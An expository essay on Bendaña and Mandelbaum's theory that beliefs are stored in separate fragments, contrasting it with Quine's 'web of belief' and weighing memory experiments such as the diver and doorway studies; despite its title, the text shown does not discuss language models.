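# Belief fragments as stored data structures: Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory and what it predicts about language models

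## What does it mean to say that a belief is a stored structure?

To believe something is to take it to be true. A person believes a vast number of things (that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, that birds are cute, that two and two make four), and at any moment nearly all of them are out of mind. Philosophers call the few that are in mind occurrent beliefs and the rest standing beliefs. Standing beliefs have to persist between uses, and the fragmentation of belief is a hypothesis about how they do so. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose that the human mind keeps its beliefs in many separate stores, or fragments, and can open, search and revise one fragment without changing the others. A person can therefore hold a belief in one fragment and its denial in another without noticing.

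Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum are philosophers who draw heavily on experimental psychology, and they mean the hypothesis literally. It concerns cognitive architecture, the fixed organisation of a mind's stores and processes, and leaves aside how the brain implements them. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a belief is, and whether such a claim makes sense depends on the answer.

### What makes a state a belief

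Most accounts of belief are versions of functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is beer in the fridge. Her belief is whatever state typically arises from evidence about the fridge and, together with her desire, produces the walk, regardless of what that state is made of.

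Functionalists disagree about where the description of the role should come from. Common-sense functionalists take it from platitudes, such as that a person who sees an elephant grazing nearby will believe that there is an elephant nearby. Psychofunctionalists take it from whatever generalisations cognitive science discovers. Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Science of Belief*, compare the psychofunctionalist approach to finding out what gold is. Laypeople pick out gold by its superficial properties, which are good enough for collecting samples. Chemists then work out whether the samples share an underlying nature, and if they do, that nature determines what counts as gold, whatever a lump looks like. Psychofunctionalists likewise use everyday talk of belief only to pick out examples to study. Psychologists may discover that beliefs form and change in ways nobody would have guessed. They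 may also find that there are no psychological laws about some states, such as hope, in which case those states have no place in the science.

Porot and Mandelbaum think belief passes this test, and some of their best evidence comes from placebo research. Smokers who wrongly believed their cigarettes contained no nicotine showed weaker activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. The opioid remifentanil worked twice as well when people believed they were receiving it, and not at all when they believed they weren't, even though they still were. Findings like these make a good case that beliefs have causal effects, but they don't show in what form the mind stores a belief. To learn that, we have to look at how people recall and revise what they believe.

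Because Bendaña and Mandelbaum are psychofunctionalists, they can treat memory experiments as evidence about the nature of belief. They assume little about belief's functional role, only that a belief can be true or false, enter into inferences, and arise from perception. They write that readers who want to reserve the word "belief" for something more reflective or respectable can read "information" instead.

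### Representations and dispositions

Representationalists about belief hold that to believe something is to have a stored mental representation that plays the right role. Dispositionalists hold that it is only to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) uses the example of a belief that there is bourbon in the cabinet. On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalist account, the believer tends to go to the cabinet when making a Manhattan, to feel let down on finding rye there, and so on, and this pattern is the belief. The encyclopedia compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert need not have any single inner item that makes them extraverted, and it is odd to ask where in the mind the extraversion sits or whether there are two copies of it. If dispositionalism is right, these questions are just as odd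 when asked about a belief.

For a representationalist, whether someone holds a particular belief is a question about what they have stored, and a representationalist can sometimes answer it. Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, or fewer than 127. It seems silly to insist on a yes or no for every item on such an endless list. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that these are empirical questions. Someone who has stored only "there are eight planets" has to infer that there are fewer than 127, and inference takes time, so the judgement about 127 should come more slowly. They add that speed alone won't settle the matter, because retrieving the password for a long-neglected website may take longer than inferring that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been Bush presidents.

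At first sight, dispositionalism explains fading beliefs better. Suppose someone slowly loses the ability to remember an acquaintance's name over a lifetime. A disposition can weaken gradually, but a representation is either in the mind or not, and there seems to be no moment at which it vanishes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer by separating storage from access. The representation may survive while becoming harder to reach, so that the person still recognises the name on hearing it long after they can no longer produce it. This seems right, but it has a drawback, which they accept. A representationalist must expect everyday yes-or-no verdicts about what people believe to fail in a wide range of cases.

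Bendaña and Mandelbaum's case against dispositionalism includes an old finding about sorting cards. People who have to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster, and make fewer mistakes, than people who have to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the same cards belong in the pile. A representationalist can explain the gap by saying that the harder instruction leaves people with a representation containing two negations, which they have to work through for each card. A dispositionalist can describe one group as disposed to sort quickly and the other as disposed to sort slowly, but that only restates the result. The argument works against anyone who denies inner structure altogether. It is weaker against a dispositionalist who accepts representations in the mind's machinery but declines to call them beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply to that opponent by talking about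 "information" instead, since the machinery must still organise its information somehow.

### Two phone books

A data structure is an arrangement of information that makes some uses of it easy and others hard. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives an example from the early 1980s. An ordinary phone book lists people by name. Hackers prized the reverse phone book, which had the same listings in order of number, because they could look up the name of the person at a given number and use it to gain that person's confidence. The owner of an ordinary phone book has the same information but would have to read hundreds of pages to find that name. The two books differ in access, meaning which questions their owner can answer quickly.

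Human memory is lopsided in the same way. Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack who immediately replies that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H when someone asks how he knows her, but struggles to answer when asked who lives in 23-H.

Suppose a household owns both the ordinary phone book and the reverse one. Each book is a store, meaning a body of information that people can search by itself, and every listing appears in both. If a neighbour gets a new number and someone corrects only the ordinary book, the reverse book still has the old number, and no one notices the contradiction until they consult both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that beliefs are stored in much the same way.

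Bendaña and Mandelbaum distinguish databases at least partly by the patterns of access they allow, whereas two phone books are separate objects however people use them. They see no important difference between two databases that the mind can open only one at a time and a single database of which it can reach only half. They say they have "absolutely no idea" how to work out what evidence could distinguish a bad search procedure from badly organised information. So for them, asking where a belief is kept means asking which other beliefs become available along with it, not where it is in the brain. That makes the theory compatible with many accounts of how neurons work, but also hard to distinguish from the rival idea of a single memory in which context changes what comes to mind.

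### The belief box and the web of belief

Philosophers have mostly used two metaphors to discuss how beliefs are stored, and only one of them is really about storage. Stephen Schiffer introduced the "belief box" in 1981, and Jerry Fodor developed it. Someone can believe, doubt or hope that tigers have stripes. On Fodor's view, the mental representation is the same in each case, but the person's relation to it differs. If we picture these relations as boxes, a representation works as a belief when it is in the belief box and as a desire when it is in the desire box. The box is a label for a functional role and, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out, is compatible with any arrangement of its contents, from one undivided heap to thousands of fragments.

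Bendaña and Mandelbaum reject the "web of belief", an account of how beliefs are organised that goes back to W. V. Quine. They spell it out as five theses and set five of their own against them. On Quine's image, all of a person's beliefs belong to one connected network, the whole network guides reasoning at any given time, and a change at one point can spread to any other. Even the belief that 9 × 3 = 27 has some connection to the belief that one's parents are immigrants. The account is attractive because people do connect beliefs about very different subjects. Someone who learned everything they know about pop music and palaeontology from the same friend, and then finds out that the friend is a liar, has reason to doubt what they learned about both.

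Bendaña and Mandelbaum regard their theory as an extension of Cherniak's (1983) *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, which they find sparse on detail. Cherniak read Quine as describing how people actually revise their beliefs, and objected that people often fail to connect what they believe. At least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that no bacteria are growing in a clear spot, but they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. According to Cherniak, they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under microbiological theory. On this account, long-term memory is a filing system, and people can connect two beliefs only when both are in short-term memory, which has room for about six items. Cherniak gives the same explanation for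 how a man who knows that flames ignite petrol can hold a lit match to a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. The man has classed the match as a source of light. The weakness of this explanation is that Cherniak infers the files from the same lapses they are supposed to explain.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum could look to memory research for detail. The closest precursor to their theory is the model in *Headed records* (Morton, Hammersley and Bekerian, 1985), which starts from the experience of remembering everything about a man except his name. In the model, memory consists of unconnected records, each with a heading. A search covers only the headings. A match retrieves the whole record but never its heading, so a name that occurs only in the heading can't be recalled. The same information can appear in several records. Fragments are similar in these ways, but Morton and colleagues held that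 records never change or disappear, whereas the mind can revise a fragment.

The idea of multiple copies has a precedent in memory research. Hintzman and Block (1971), in *Repetition and Memory*, showed 44 people a list of 50 words, some of which appeared twice, and then asked them where in the list each word had appeared. When people gave two positions for a repeated word, their estimate of the first position depended on where the word had first appeared and not on where it was repeated, and the reverse held for the second estimate. If repetition only strengthened a single memory trace, people should not have remembered the two positions separately. Hintzman and Block concluded that each occurrence leaves its own trace. Hintzman (2010) still found that independent traces fitted such data better than a single strengthened one, but also that repetition can make a word seem less recent, which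 neither hypothesis explains. A trace of having seen a word is also very different from a belief, so this work is more a precedent for the idea than evidence for it.

### Fragments in a model and fragments in a mind

Many philosophers who write about fragmented belief make no claim about how beliefs are stored. Egan recounts in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker make sense of such a person by assigning them several bodies of belief, each internally coherent, that guide behaviour on different occasions. Elga and Rayo use a table that pairs each kind of situation with the information the person can use in it, and they say explicitly that the rows need not match any parts of a realistic psychology.

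Bendaña and Mandelbaum's chapter appeared in the collection *The Fragmented Mind*. In a review of the same title, Aronowitz (2023) divides the contributors into dispositionalists and representationalists and argues that some questions asked by one camp cannot be restated in the other's terms.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the creation of a new fragment as a mental event that happens at a particular time and has causes. For example, Aronowitz might see a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class and store what it shows apart from everything else she knows about pastry. Her awareness of being somewhere new could cause this, even if nothing on the chart contradicts what she believed before. A dispositionalist has no such event to explain. On that view, a person has two fragments just when two stretches of their behaviour fit different sets of beliefs, so a fragment may have no clear beginning,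 and a new fragment that conflicts with nothing is impossible by definition. The dispositionalist can still ask when someone's behaviour becomes inconsistent, but that is a different question from when a new fragment is stored.

The other example comes from Egan, who asks how to stop belief states from multiplying until they merely summarise the behaviour they should explain. Elga and Rayo face this problem because they choose how finely to divide the rows of their table. They want enough rows to capture what the person does, but few enough to keep the table systematic. Aronowitz says the problem does not arise for a representationalist, because a person has however many fragments they have, and that cannot be too many. This is true of the person, but a theorist cannot count fragments directly and could posit a new one for every awkward result. Bendaña and Mandelbaum therefore need rules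 for when a new fragment opens and which existing one a situation activates. They propose some, which they call speculative.

Aronowitz also suspects that writers on fragmentation explain too much by what is inside the head. Egan imagines a woman called Lucille who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but who answers "yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Egan thinks that both questions require the same information. Aronowitz disagrees, because the yes-or-no question gives Lucille the name, and almost anybody would find it easier. We can explain that difference without dividing Lucille's beliefs. Evidence for separate stores comes from cases where a change of context, such as a new room, tells the person nothing relevant but still changes the answer.

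## What exactly does the theory claim, and what does it deny?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum reject five theses, which they call the Web, and propose five of their own, which they call Fragmentation. Each thesis of the Web has a counterpart in Fragmentation.

| Issue | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| How many stores there are | Unity: a single database holds all of a person's beliefs. | Isolation: beliefs sit in separate stores, and the mind can open each one independently. |
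| How much a revision takes into account | Quineanism: revision depends on features of the whole set of beliefs. | Locality: revision normally takes place inside one fragment at a time. |
| What happens to contradictions | Consistency: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to stay consistent with it. | Inconsistency: a contradiction inside a fragment sets off revision, but a contradiction between two fragments need not. |
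| Whether there are copies | Uniqueness: no stored belief has a duplicate. | Redundancy: several fragments may each hold a copy of the same belief. |
| Which beliefs resist revision | Conservatism: the more further changes a revision would require, the less likely it is to happen. | Multiple Resistance: the beliefs hardest to revise are those with the most copies. |

The "features of the whole set" in Quineanism are properties such as overall simplicity, which nobody could judge from a handful of beliefs. Consistency is mainly about form. It forbids storing a representation together with its negation, but leaves open what happens when two beliefs clash only because they are about the same thing and the believer doesn't know it.

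### How the theses conflict

The Web is true only if all five of its theses are true, so Isolation is enough to refute it, because beliefs can't all be in one store and also be spread over several. The other pairs conflict less directly. For instance, Locality would be trivially true of someone with a single fragment, and Quineanism could be true of them too, so ruling out Quineanism takes both Locality and Isolation. Inconsistency keeps part of the thesis it opposes, because the mind still removes contradictions within each fragment.

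Redundancy is a stronger claim than the familiar idea that people can think of one thing in two ways. In Aronowitz's example, someone thinks of Havel the politician and Havel the playwright without realising that they are the same man. This person might believe of each that he was born in Prague. The two beliefs are about the same man and city, but they contain different concepts, so neither is a copy of the other, and a defender of Uniqueness can accept both. Redundancy allows the same representation, built from the same concepts, to occur in two fragments, just as one word can occur twice on a page. The mind can then use or change one occurrence without the other. Philosophers often explain the Havel case with mental files, each of which collects what a person believes about a thing under one way of thinking of it. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* defends a model of belief that includes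 both files and fragments, arguing that they explain different things.

The theory also claims that the same belief can be stored more than once, which a model of behaviour doesn't need. In Egan's model of David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, both of the mental maps that guide Lewis show the street and the railway as parallel, so he acts on that belief everywhere. In the model, this means only that two sets of beliefs overlap. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, Lewis would have two stored copies of the belief, and one could change without the other.

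Conservatism and Multiple Resistance, as stated, don't contradict each other. Both would be true if the beliefs with the most copies were also the ones whose loss would force the most other changes. This is plausible, since Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that a belief with more copies has more connections to other beliefs. They get a conflict by also assuming that giving up a rule of logic would force more changes than giving up a belief about oneself, and that beliefs about oneself have the most copies.

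### Accepting some theses without the others

Multiple Resistance matters only if Redundancy is true, and Redundancy requires Isolation because it places copies of a belief in different fragments. Isolation could be true without either of them. A mind could have separate stores with no duplicate entries, like a household with a phone book and a recipe book. A mind could also regularly compare its separate stores and remove any contradictions, in which case Isolation would be true and Inconsistency false.

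Isolation without Locality is also possible, but it might not last. Egan points out that if every fragment took in every new piece of evidence, the fragments would grow more and more alike. It would also be hard to explain how anyone became fragmented. Someone who learns the name of the youngest von Trapp child, but can later recall it only on some occasions, must have a fragment that never took in the name.

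The opposite combination is a single store that tolerates contradictions. Egan argues that this doesn't help explain people like Lewis. It is hard to say how someone would act on a geometrically impossible map of Princeton, but presumably they would be at a loss everywhere or choose directions at random. Lewis, however, acted sensibly on one consistent map in some places and on another elsewhere. Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the same point by asking how you would manage your hygiene if you believed that your bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes. The argument works well against a single store whose entire contents are always in use, but not against one from which only some beliefs come to mind at a time.

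### What each theory predicts

Suppose Ruth has one fragment for work and one for home. The work fragment contains the belief that the swimming pool is closed on Mondays, which she heard from a colleague, and the belief that she herself is reliable. The home fragment contains the belief that if the pool is closed on Mondays, her son has no lesson this week, and a second copy of the belief that she is reliable. Ruth therefore has four stored beliefs. On the Web view she would have three, all in one store, because Uniqueness rules out the second copy.

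One evening at home, Ruth reads in an old leaflet that the pool is not closed on Mondays. On the Web view, this conflicts with what her colleague told her, so she has to give up one of the two beliefs. The Web view therefore predicts that people resolve contradictions as they learn, other things being equal. On Fragmentation, the leaflet changes only the home fragment, where nothing contradicts it, so Ruth ends up with both beliefs without noticing the conflict.

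Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that people will be very likely to store inconsistent information. This doesn't follow from the thesis of Inconsistency alone, which only permits contradictions between fragments. People must also often meet conflicting claims, believe them, and store them separately. The Web's prediction also allows some exceptions, because its defenders can treat a leftover contradiction as a slip, like a wrong sum by someone who knows how to add. Contradictions would have to be common and systematic to refute it.

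Suppose a colleague at the office and a neighbour in Ruth's kitchen each ask her whether the pool is closed on Mondays. On the Web view, she gives both the same answer, because all her beliefs guide her each time and the room is irrelevant to the pool's hours. On Fragmentation, she says yes at the office and no in the kitchen. More generally, Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that changing an irrelevant part of the context can be enough to produce independent responses to the same question.

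Both predictions need assumptions beyond the five theses. Quineanism, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum state it, is about what belief revision is sensitive to. To get the Web's prediction, they read it as requiring a person's entire set of beliefs to guide reasoning and behaviour, which Egan calls beliefs being "always on". Fragmentation's prediction assumes that irrelevant features, such as the room, determine which fragment opens. That assumption comes from their separate proposals about how the mind searches for fragments. If the question alone selected the fragment, Ruth would give the same answer in both rooms.

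Egan also suspects that selecting fragments by setting is too crude. In a case adapted from Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess in his common room while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. Two different bodies of belief seem to guide his moves and his advice at once, in a single setting. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that both fragments are open, but they expect conflicting fragments that are open together to merge. They might do better to say that Ron's play is a skill that doesn't draw on beliefs about strategy, though that is hard to believe of all expert chess.

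The remaining disagreement is about which beliefs are hardest to shift. Suppose, leaving the leaflet aside, that Ruth has worked out that her son has no lesson. On the Web, giving up her belief about the pool would force her to give up that conclusion too, but she could stop believing that she is reliable without changing anything else in the example. Conservatism therefore makes the belief about the pool harder to shift. Multiple Resistance makes her belief that she is reliable harder to shift, because it has two copies and her belief about the pool has one.

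Conservatism and Consistency predict that people's beliefs about logic and mathematics will be among the hardest to revise, since changing one could require infinitely many other changes. Multiple Resistance, together with the assumption that beliefs about oneself have the most copies, predicts that people will cling hardest to beliefs such as that they are good or smart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum ask readers to imagine hearing that mathematicians have invented algebras in which 2 + 2 needn't equal 4, and then that top ethicists have observed them closely and concluded that they are very bad people. Readers might be curious about the algebras but would fiercely resist the ethicists' verdict. That seems right, but the comparison is unfair, because nobody has to give up ordinary arithmetic to accept that someone has invented a different algebra.

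### Why belief is not closed

Belief is closed under conjunction if everyone who believes P and believes Q also believes P-and-Q. It is closed under known entailment if everyone who believes P, and knows that P entails Q, also believes Q. Bendaña and Mandelbaum note that both principles fail on almost any fragmented view. Before she found the leaflet, Ruth believed at work that the pool was closed on Mondays, and believed at home that her son had no lesson when the pool was closed. Neither fragment contained both beliefs, so she didn't believe their conjunction, and on Monday she packed his swimming bag.

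Egan describes a real case in which a friend from graduate school was watching television when a thunderstorm cut the power. The friend decided to check email instead and went upstairs to switch on the computer. On Egan's account, learning of the power cut updated the fragment containing the belief that televisions need power, but not the fragment containing the belief that computers do.

Many formal models can't represent such a person. If a model represents someone's beliefs by the set of possible situations they haven't ruled out, it implies that they believe whatever is true in all of them, including every logical consequence of their beliefs. Elga and Rayo, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022), avoid this result with a decision theory that represents a single state of mind by a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of belief), one for each condition under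 which the person might have to choose.

However, failures of closure are weak evidence against the Web, because none of its five theses requires people to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Consistency means not holding contradictory beliefs, and people can fail to draw a conclusion without contradicting themselves.

Closure under conjunction can also fail for reasons unrelated to storage. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, discusses Anna, a historian who believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that at least one is false. Lai concludes that Anna's beliefs are fragmented, because someone who could hold every claim and its justification in mind at once would have no grounds for doubt. But if Anna is 99 per cent sure of each of 300 independent claims, the probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, however good her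 memory is. Lai fears that taking account of evidence Anna has never come across would lead to scepticism about everyday beliefs, but Anna can believe a claim while having a one per cent doubt about it.

### Does anyone hold the whole Web?

The chapter's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, calls the model of a single web "widely assumed". In the chapter, Bendaña and Mandelbaum say they are not very concerned with whether any philosopher explicitly endorsed all five theses. They claim that the theses are implicit in many modern models of cognitive architecture, but their examples show less than that. In EPIC and SOAR, two computational models of human cognition, and in many Bayesian models, any information in memory is available to guide a task. That is close to "always on", but it doesn't settle whether memory contains duplicates or which beliefs are hardest to revise.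 Bendaña and Mandelbaum also acknowledge that the interpretation of Quine's remarks is contentious.

Lai finds a similar view in epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory, which all represent a person as having one belief system that guides everything they do. But Lai treats consistency as a separate assumption and cites Peter Klein as rejecting it, because Klein argues that it can be rational to believe every member of a large inconsistent set. So some philosophers accept parts of the Web without accepting the rest.

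Evidence against all five theses taken together may therefore not rule out weaker unified views. *Against fragmentation*, by Norby, draws one such view from memory research, on which beliefs in the same store can come to mind in response to different cues. This view keeps Unity but, like Fragmentation, predicts that someone could hold contradictory beliefs without noticing and could answer the same question differently in different rooms. Bendaña and Mandelbaum might count it as a version of their own theory, because they see little difference between separate stores and limited access to one store. They also write that they have not established that the Web is false or that Fragmentation is true, and they suspect that the truth is somewhere in between.

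### A weaker version

In his doctoral dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, Bendaña (2024) uses the name Fragmentation for a much weaker claim. At a minimum, the claim is that the mind's access to information is best modelled as selective and dependent on some variable, rather than global and always on. The variable could be a room, a cue or the wording of a question.

Minimal Fragmentation is far easier to defend than the 2021 theory, because almost everyone accepts that recall is selective. But it drops the 2021 theory's claims about where revision takes place, whether contradictions survive, whether beliefs have copies, and why some beliefs are hard to change. It keeps only part of Isolation, because Norby's single store with its many cues would satisfy the minimal claim. In Ruth's case, minimal Fragmentation allows that she may not think of her colleague's remark at home,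 but it doesn't predict that she will come to believe the opposite there.

Bendaña argues that selective access alone has consequences for what beliefs are. He thinks it undercuts some classic arguments that representationalism credits people with too few beliefs, and that it weakens simple forms of dispositionalism as explanations. He also concludes that norms of rationality can't both be impersonal and apply across fragments. If no norm applies across fragments, contradictions between them are never irrational, however severe the contradictions and however ideal the thinker.

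An objection in *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* is a bigger problem for Minimal Fragmentation than for the 2021 theory. The chapter discusses people whose automatic reactions to a group conflict with their stated views, and argues that if beliefs are stored representations, access rather than fragmentation explains the conflict. Minimal Fragmentation is only a claim about access, so its defenders can't reply that it explains something more. Defenders of the 2021 theory can, because Locality and Redundancy are about what happens to beliefs that can't currently be accessed. Suppose a quarrel at home convinces Ruth that she is unreliable. If her mind had only one copy of the belief that she is reliable, and the quarrel erased it, she couldn't return to that belief at the office the next morning. On the 2021 theory, the copy in her work fragment is still there. Someone who thinks there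 is only one store, without duplicates, has to say instead that the quarrel added a new belief and left the old one in place.

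## How is a fragment found, and where does new information go?

The five theses allow Ruth to have a work fragment and a home fragment, but they don't explain why the work fragment opens when she walks into the office. To explain this, Bendaña and Mandelbaum add five principles about how the mind finds fragments and where it puts new information. They present these as a first hypothesis that intuition and existing data don't obviously rule out. Some of the principles have experimental support, and others have none so far.

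### Headings and places

Every fragment has a heading, which is usually the person's concept of a place. According to the Headings Principle, when people see or hear something, their minds first look for a match among the headings, not among the contents of fragments. According to the Environmental Principle, entering a new environment opens a new fragment, and what the person learns there goes into it.

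Suppose you visit a café called Bar Bert for the first time, and your mind opens a Bar Bert fragment. You learn the word "pusillanimous" there, and come to believe that cowards are pusillanimous and that the word is a needlessly pretentious synonym for "cowardly". Both beliefs go into that fragment, so a later mention of Bar Bert should help you recall that cowards are pusillanimous, even though the café has nothing to do with cowardice.

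Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that if someone asks you for a needlessly pretentious synonym, coming up with "pusillanimous" will bring back everything else in the Bar Bert fragment. But the question doesn't mention Bar Bert, so it is unclear how you would find the word by searching the fragments' headings, and the example seems to require searching their contents.

Suppose you go on to Cafe Cat, which is also new to you, and a friend there tells you that Bar Bert has stopped opening on Sundays. That information goes into your new Cafe Cat fragment. When someone later mentions Bar Bert, the Bar Bert fragment opens but the Cafe Cat fragment doesn't, even if the Cafe Cat fragment contains more information about Bar Bert. So the theory predicts that you will agree when another friend suggests meeting at Bar Bert on Sunday.

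Psychologists could test this by teaching people facts about one place while they are in another, and later giving them the name of one of the two places as a cue. The Headings Principle predicts that the name of the place where they learned a fact should be a better cue than the name of the place the fact is about. That would be surprising, since someone who hears in a pub that a colleague is moving to Leeds will usually remember it when the colleague's name comes up. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't cite any such experiment.

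The principles also don't explain why the news in this example goes into only one fragment. Your friend can't tell you about Bar Bert without mentioning it, and on the Headings Principle, mentioning Bar Bert opens the Bar Bert fragment. Both fragments should therefore be open when you hear the news.

### Copying important information

Suppose you become a regular at Bar Bert and learn there one day that warblers pass through New York in May. Because you already know the café, the fact goes into your existing Bar Bert fragment rather than a new one. This is inconvenient if you want to see more warblers. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the mind can copy information that matters to the person into a new fragment with its own heading, such as "warbler". Headings are initially places, but any concept can become one if the person cares enough about it. When other tasks are taking up the person's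 attention, which psychologists call being under load, the information stays only in the original fragment.

Copying would explain why people don't make the Cafe Cat mistake all the time, since you might copy news about your favourite café into its own fragment. It also makes the mistake harder to test for, because if people remember the news, a defender of the theory can always say that it must have mattered to them. A fair test would have to use facts that participants have already rated as unimportant, and keep participants busy with another task while they learn those facts.

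### The search, step by step

The other three principles are fallbacks for when no heading matches. The Secondary Property Principle directs the search to some other noticeable feature of the situation, such as the tree in which a warbler is sitting. The Recency Principle directs it to a fragment that has been open very recently. The Size Principle directs it to the largest fragment, meaning the one with the most links between distinct beliefs. Put together, the principles give this procedure for answering a question:

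1. Search the fragment that is already open, which is normally the one for your present surroundings.
2. If the answer isn't there, look for a fragment whose heading matches the subject of the question.
3. If there is none, look for a heading that matches something else in the situation or in the question.
4. If that fails, reopen the fragment that was open most recently.
5. If that fails too, search the largest fragment.

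If you are watching birds in a park and wonder when warblers pass through New York, you first search the park fragment and find nothing. If you once copied the fact into a warbler fragment, you find it at step 2. Otherwise you try "tree", because you can see one, or "New York", because it is part of the question, but neither fragment contains the answer. You then succeed at step 4 only if you have come straight from Bar Bert, and at step 5 only if Bar Bert is your largest fragment. If both steps fail, you can't answer, although the fact is still in your memory and a mention of Bar Bert would bring it back.

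When Bendaña and Mandelbaum work through this case, they leave out step 4 and use recency only to choose among fragments that share a secondary heading, such as several fragments about trees. Someone who had just left Bar Bert would find the answer with the five-step procedure but might miss it without step 4.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the fallbacks also determine where new information goes. In their example, you see warblers in a familiar place, have no warbler fragment, and put what you learn into a tree fragment. But they also hold that a familiar place opens its own fragment, which is why the fact about May went into the Bar Bert fragment. If every familiar place has a fragment, it is hard to see when the mind would need a fallback for storage.

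### Remembering better in the same place

If place concepts are headings, people should remember things better where they learned them. The best-known evidence is a 1975 experiment by Godden and Baddeley. Sixteen divers listened to lists of words on land or underwater, then tried to recall them a few minutes later in either the same environment or the other one. They recalled many more words in the same environment.

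Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, found no published replication of the experiment, so he ran one with 16 divers in a heated swimming pool in Amsterdam. He calculated that he had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the divers recalled words no better in the environment where they had learned them. They recalled words learned on land about equally well in both places, and words learned underwater better on land.

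After another researcher found mistakes in the analysis, Murre (2022) reported in an addendum that the combination of learning and recall environments did have a statistically significant effect, but still not the one that Godden and Baddeley found. Differences in procedure may also have mattered. The original divers spent four days in cold open water off Scotland, about seven metres down, whereas Murre's did all four conditions in about an hour and a half, in a pool 1.8 metres deep, while a television crew filmed them. A pool may differ less from dry land than the sea does.

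*Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 2,177 participants, also found that people remember more when the context at test matches the context at learning, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person tested in the same context does better than about 63 per cent of people tested in a different one.

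An effect of this size supports the idea that context is one cue among several. It is smaller than we might expect if changing rooms made the fragment containing the words inaccessible. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reply that the experimenter's request for "the words you learned earlier" also helps people find the right fragment. That is plausible, but it means the room contributes only a little to the search.

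Recognition tests are another problem for the Headings Principle. In a recall test, people produce the words themselves, whereas in a recognition test they see each word and say whether it was on the list. Context effects are less reliable in recognition, and Murre notes that researchers once thought they didn't occur there, though several later studies have found them. The ordinary explanation, that seeing the word makes up for the missing context, conflicts with a strict reading of the Headings Principle. On that reading, seeing "stapler" shouldn't help anyone find a closed fragment, because the word is part of the fragment's contents and not its heading.

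### Forgetting at doorways

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also appeal to an experiment in Radvansky and Copeland's *Walking through doorways causes forgetting* (2006). Participants moved between tables in virtual rooms, putting down one object and picking up another at each table. To reach the next table, they either crossed a large room or walked the same distance through a door into a new room. On the way, the name of an object appeared, such as "red cube", and they had to say whether it was the one they were carrying or the one they had just put down. They made more mistakes after going through a door. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that, other things being equal, each new room opens a new fragment and the previous one becomes inactive.

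In a follow-up, Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin (2011) found the effect on small computer screens and in a real laboratory. With small screens, 55 people failed to recognise 12 per cent of the objects after crossing a room and 19 per cent after going through a door. In the real rooms, 60 people carried six coloured blocks at a time in a covered box, and failed to recognise 23 per cent after crossing a room and 28 per cent after going through a door.

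Their third experiment is the most relevant to headings, because on some trials the 48 participants returned to the room where they had picked up the object. If a room's concept is the heading of a fragment, going back should reopen that fragment and restore the memory. Participants missed 11 per cent of objects when they stayed in one room, 14 per cent after going through one door, and 16 per cent after going through a door and back. Returning didn't help, so Radvansky and colleagues rejected the explanation that people forget because they are no longer in the original context. They propose instead that someone who carries a cube into another room has a record of it for each room, and that the two records interfere.

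Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite this paper but don't discuss the result. They could reply that being back in the original room might have helped a little. Participants missed 20 per cent of objects when they went through two doors into a third room, significantly more than when they went back, even though they walked equally far and went through equally many doors. However, participants who ended up in a third room had also been in three rooms instead of two, and on Radvansky and colleagues' account more rooms means more interference. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does count against the simple prediction that going back makes the memory as accessible as before.

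The doorway effect is also less robust than its fame suggests. In *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021) found no reliable increase in forgetting in any of four experiments. In the first, 29 people wearing virtual-reality headsets recognised about 95 per cent of the objects they were carrying, with or without a door. That left little room for improvement, so in the second experiment 45 people also counted backwards. They still recognised about as many objects after a door, but they more often accepted descriptions that mixed up two objects, such as "blue cone" after seeing a blue cube and a red cone (38 per cent of the time after a door and 30 per cent without one).

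These two experiments may not be a fair test of the Environmental Principle, because all the rooms looked the same. Headings are concepts of places, and if people used one concept for all the rooms, no new fragment would have opened. In the other two experiments, 26 people watched a video of a walk along a corridor and another 26 took the walk themselves, with or without curtains dividing the corridor. They then tried to put photographs of butterflies back in their original arrangement, and the curtains made no difference. But they did this where they had memorised the arrangement, and the Headings Principle predicts no forgetting there. So these results are evidence against a general doorway effect, but not against fragments.

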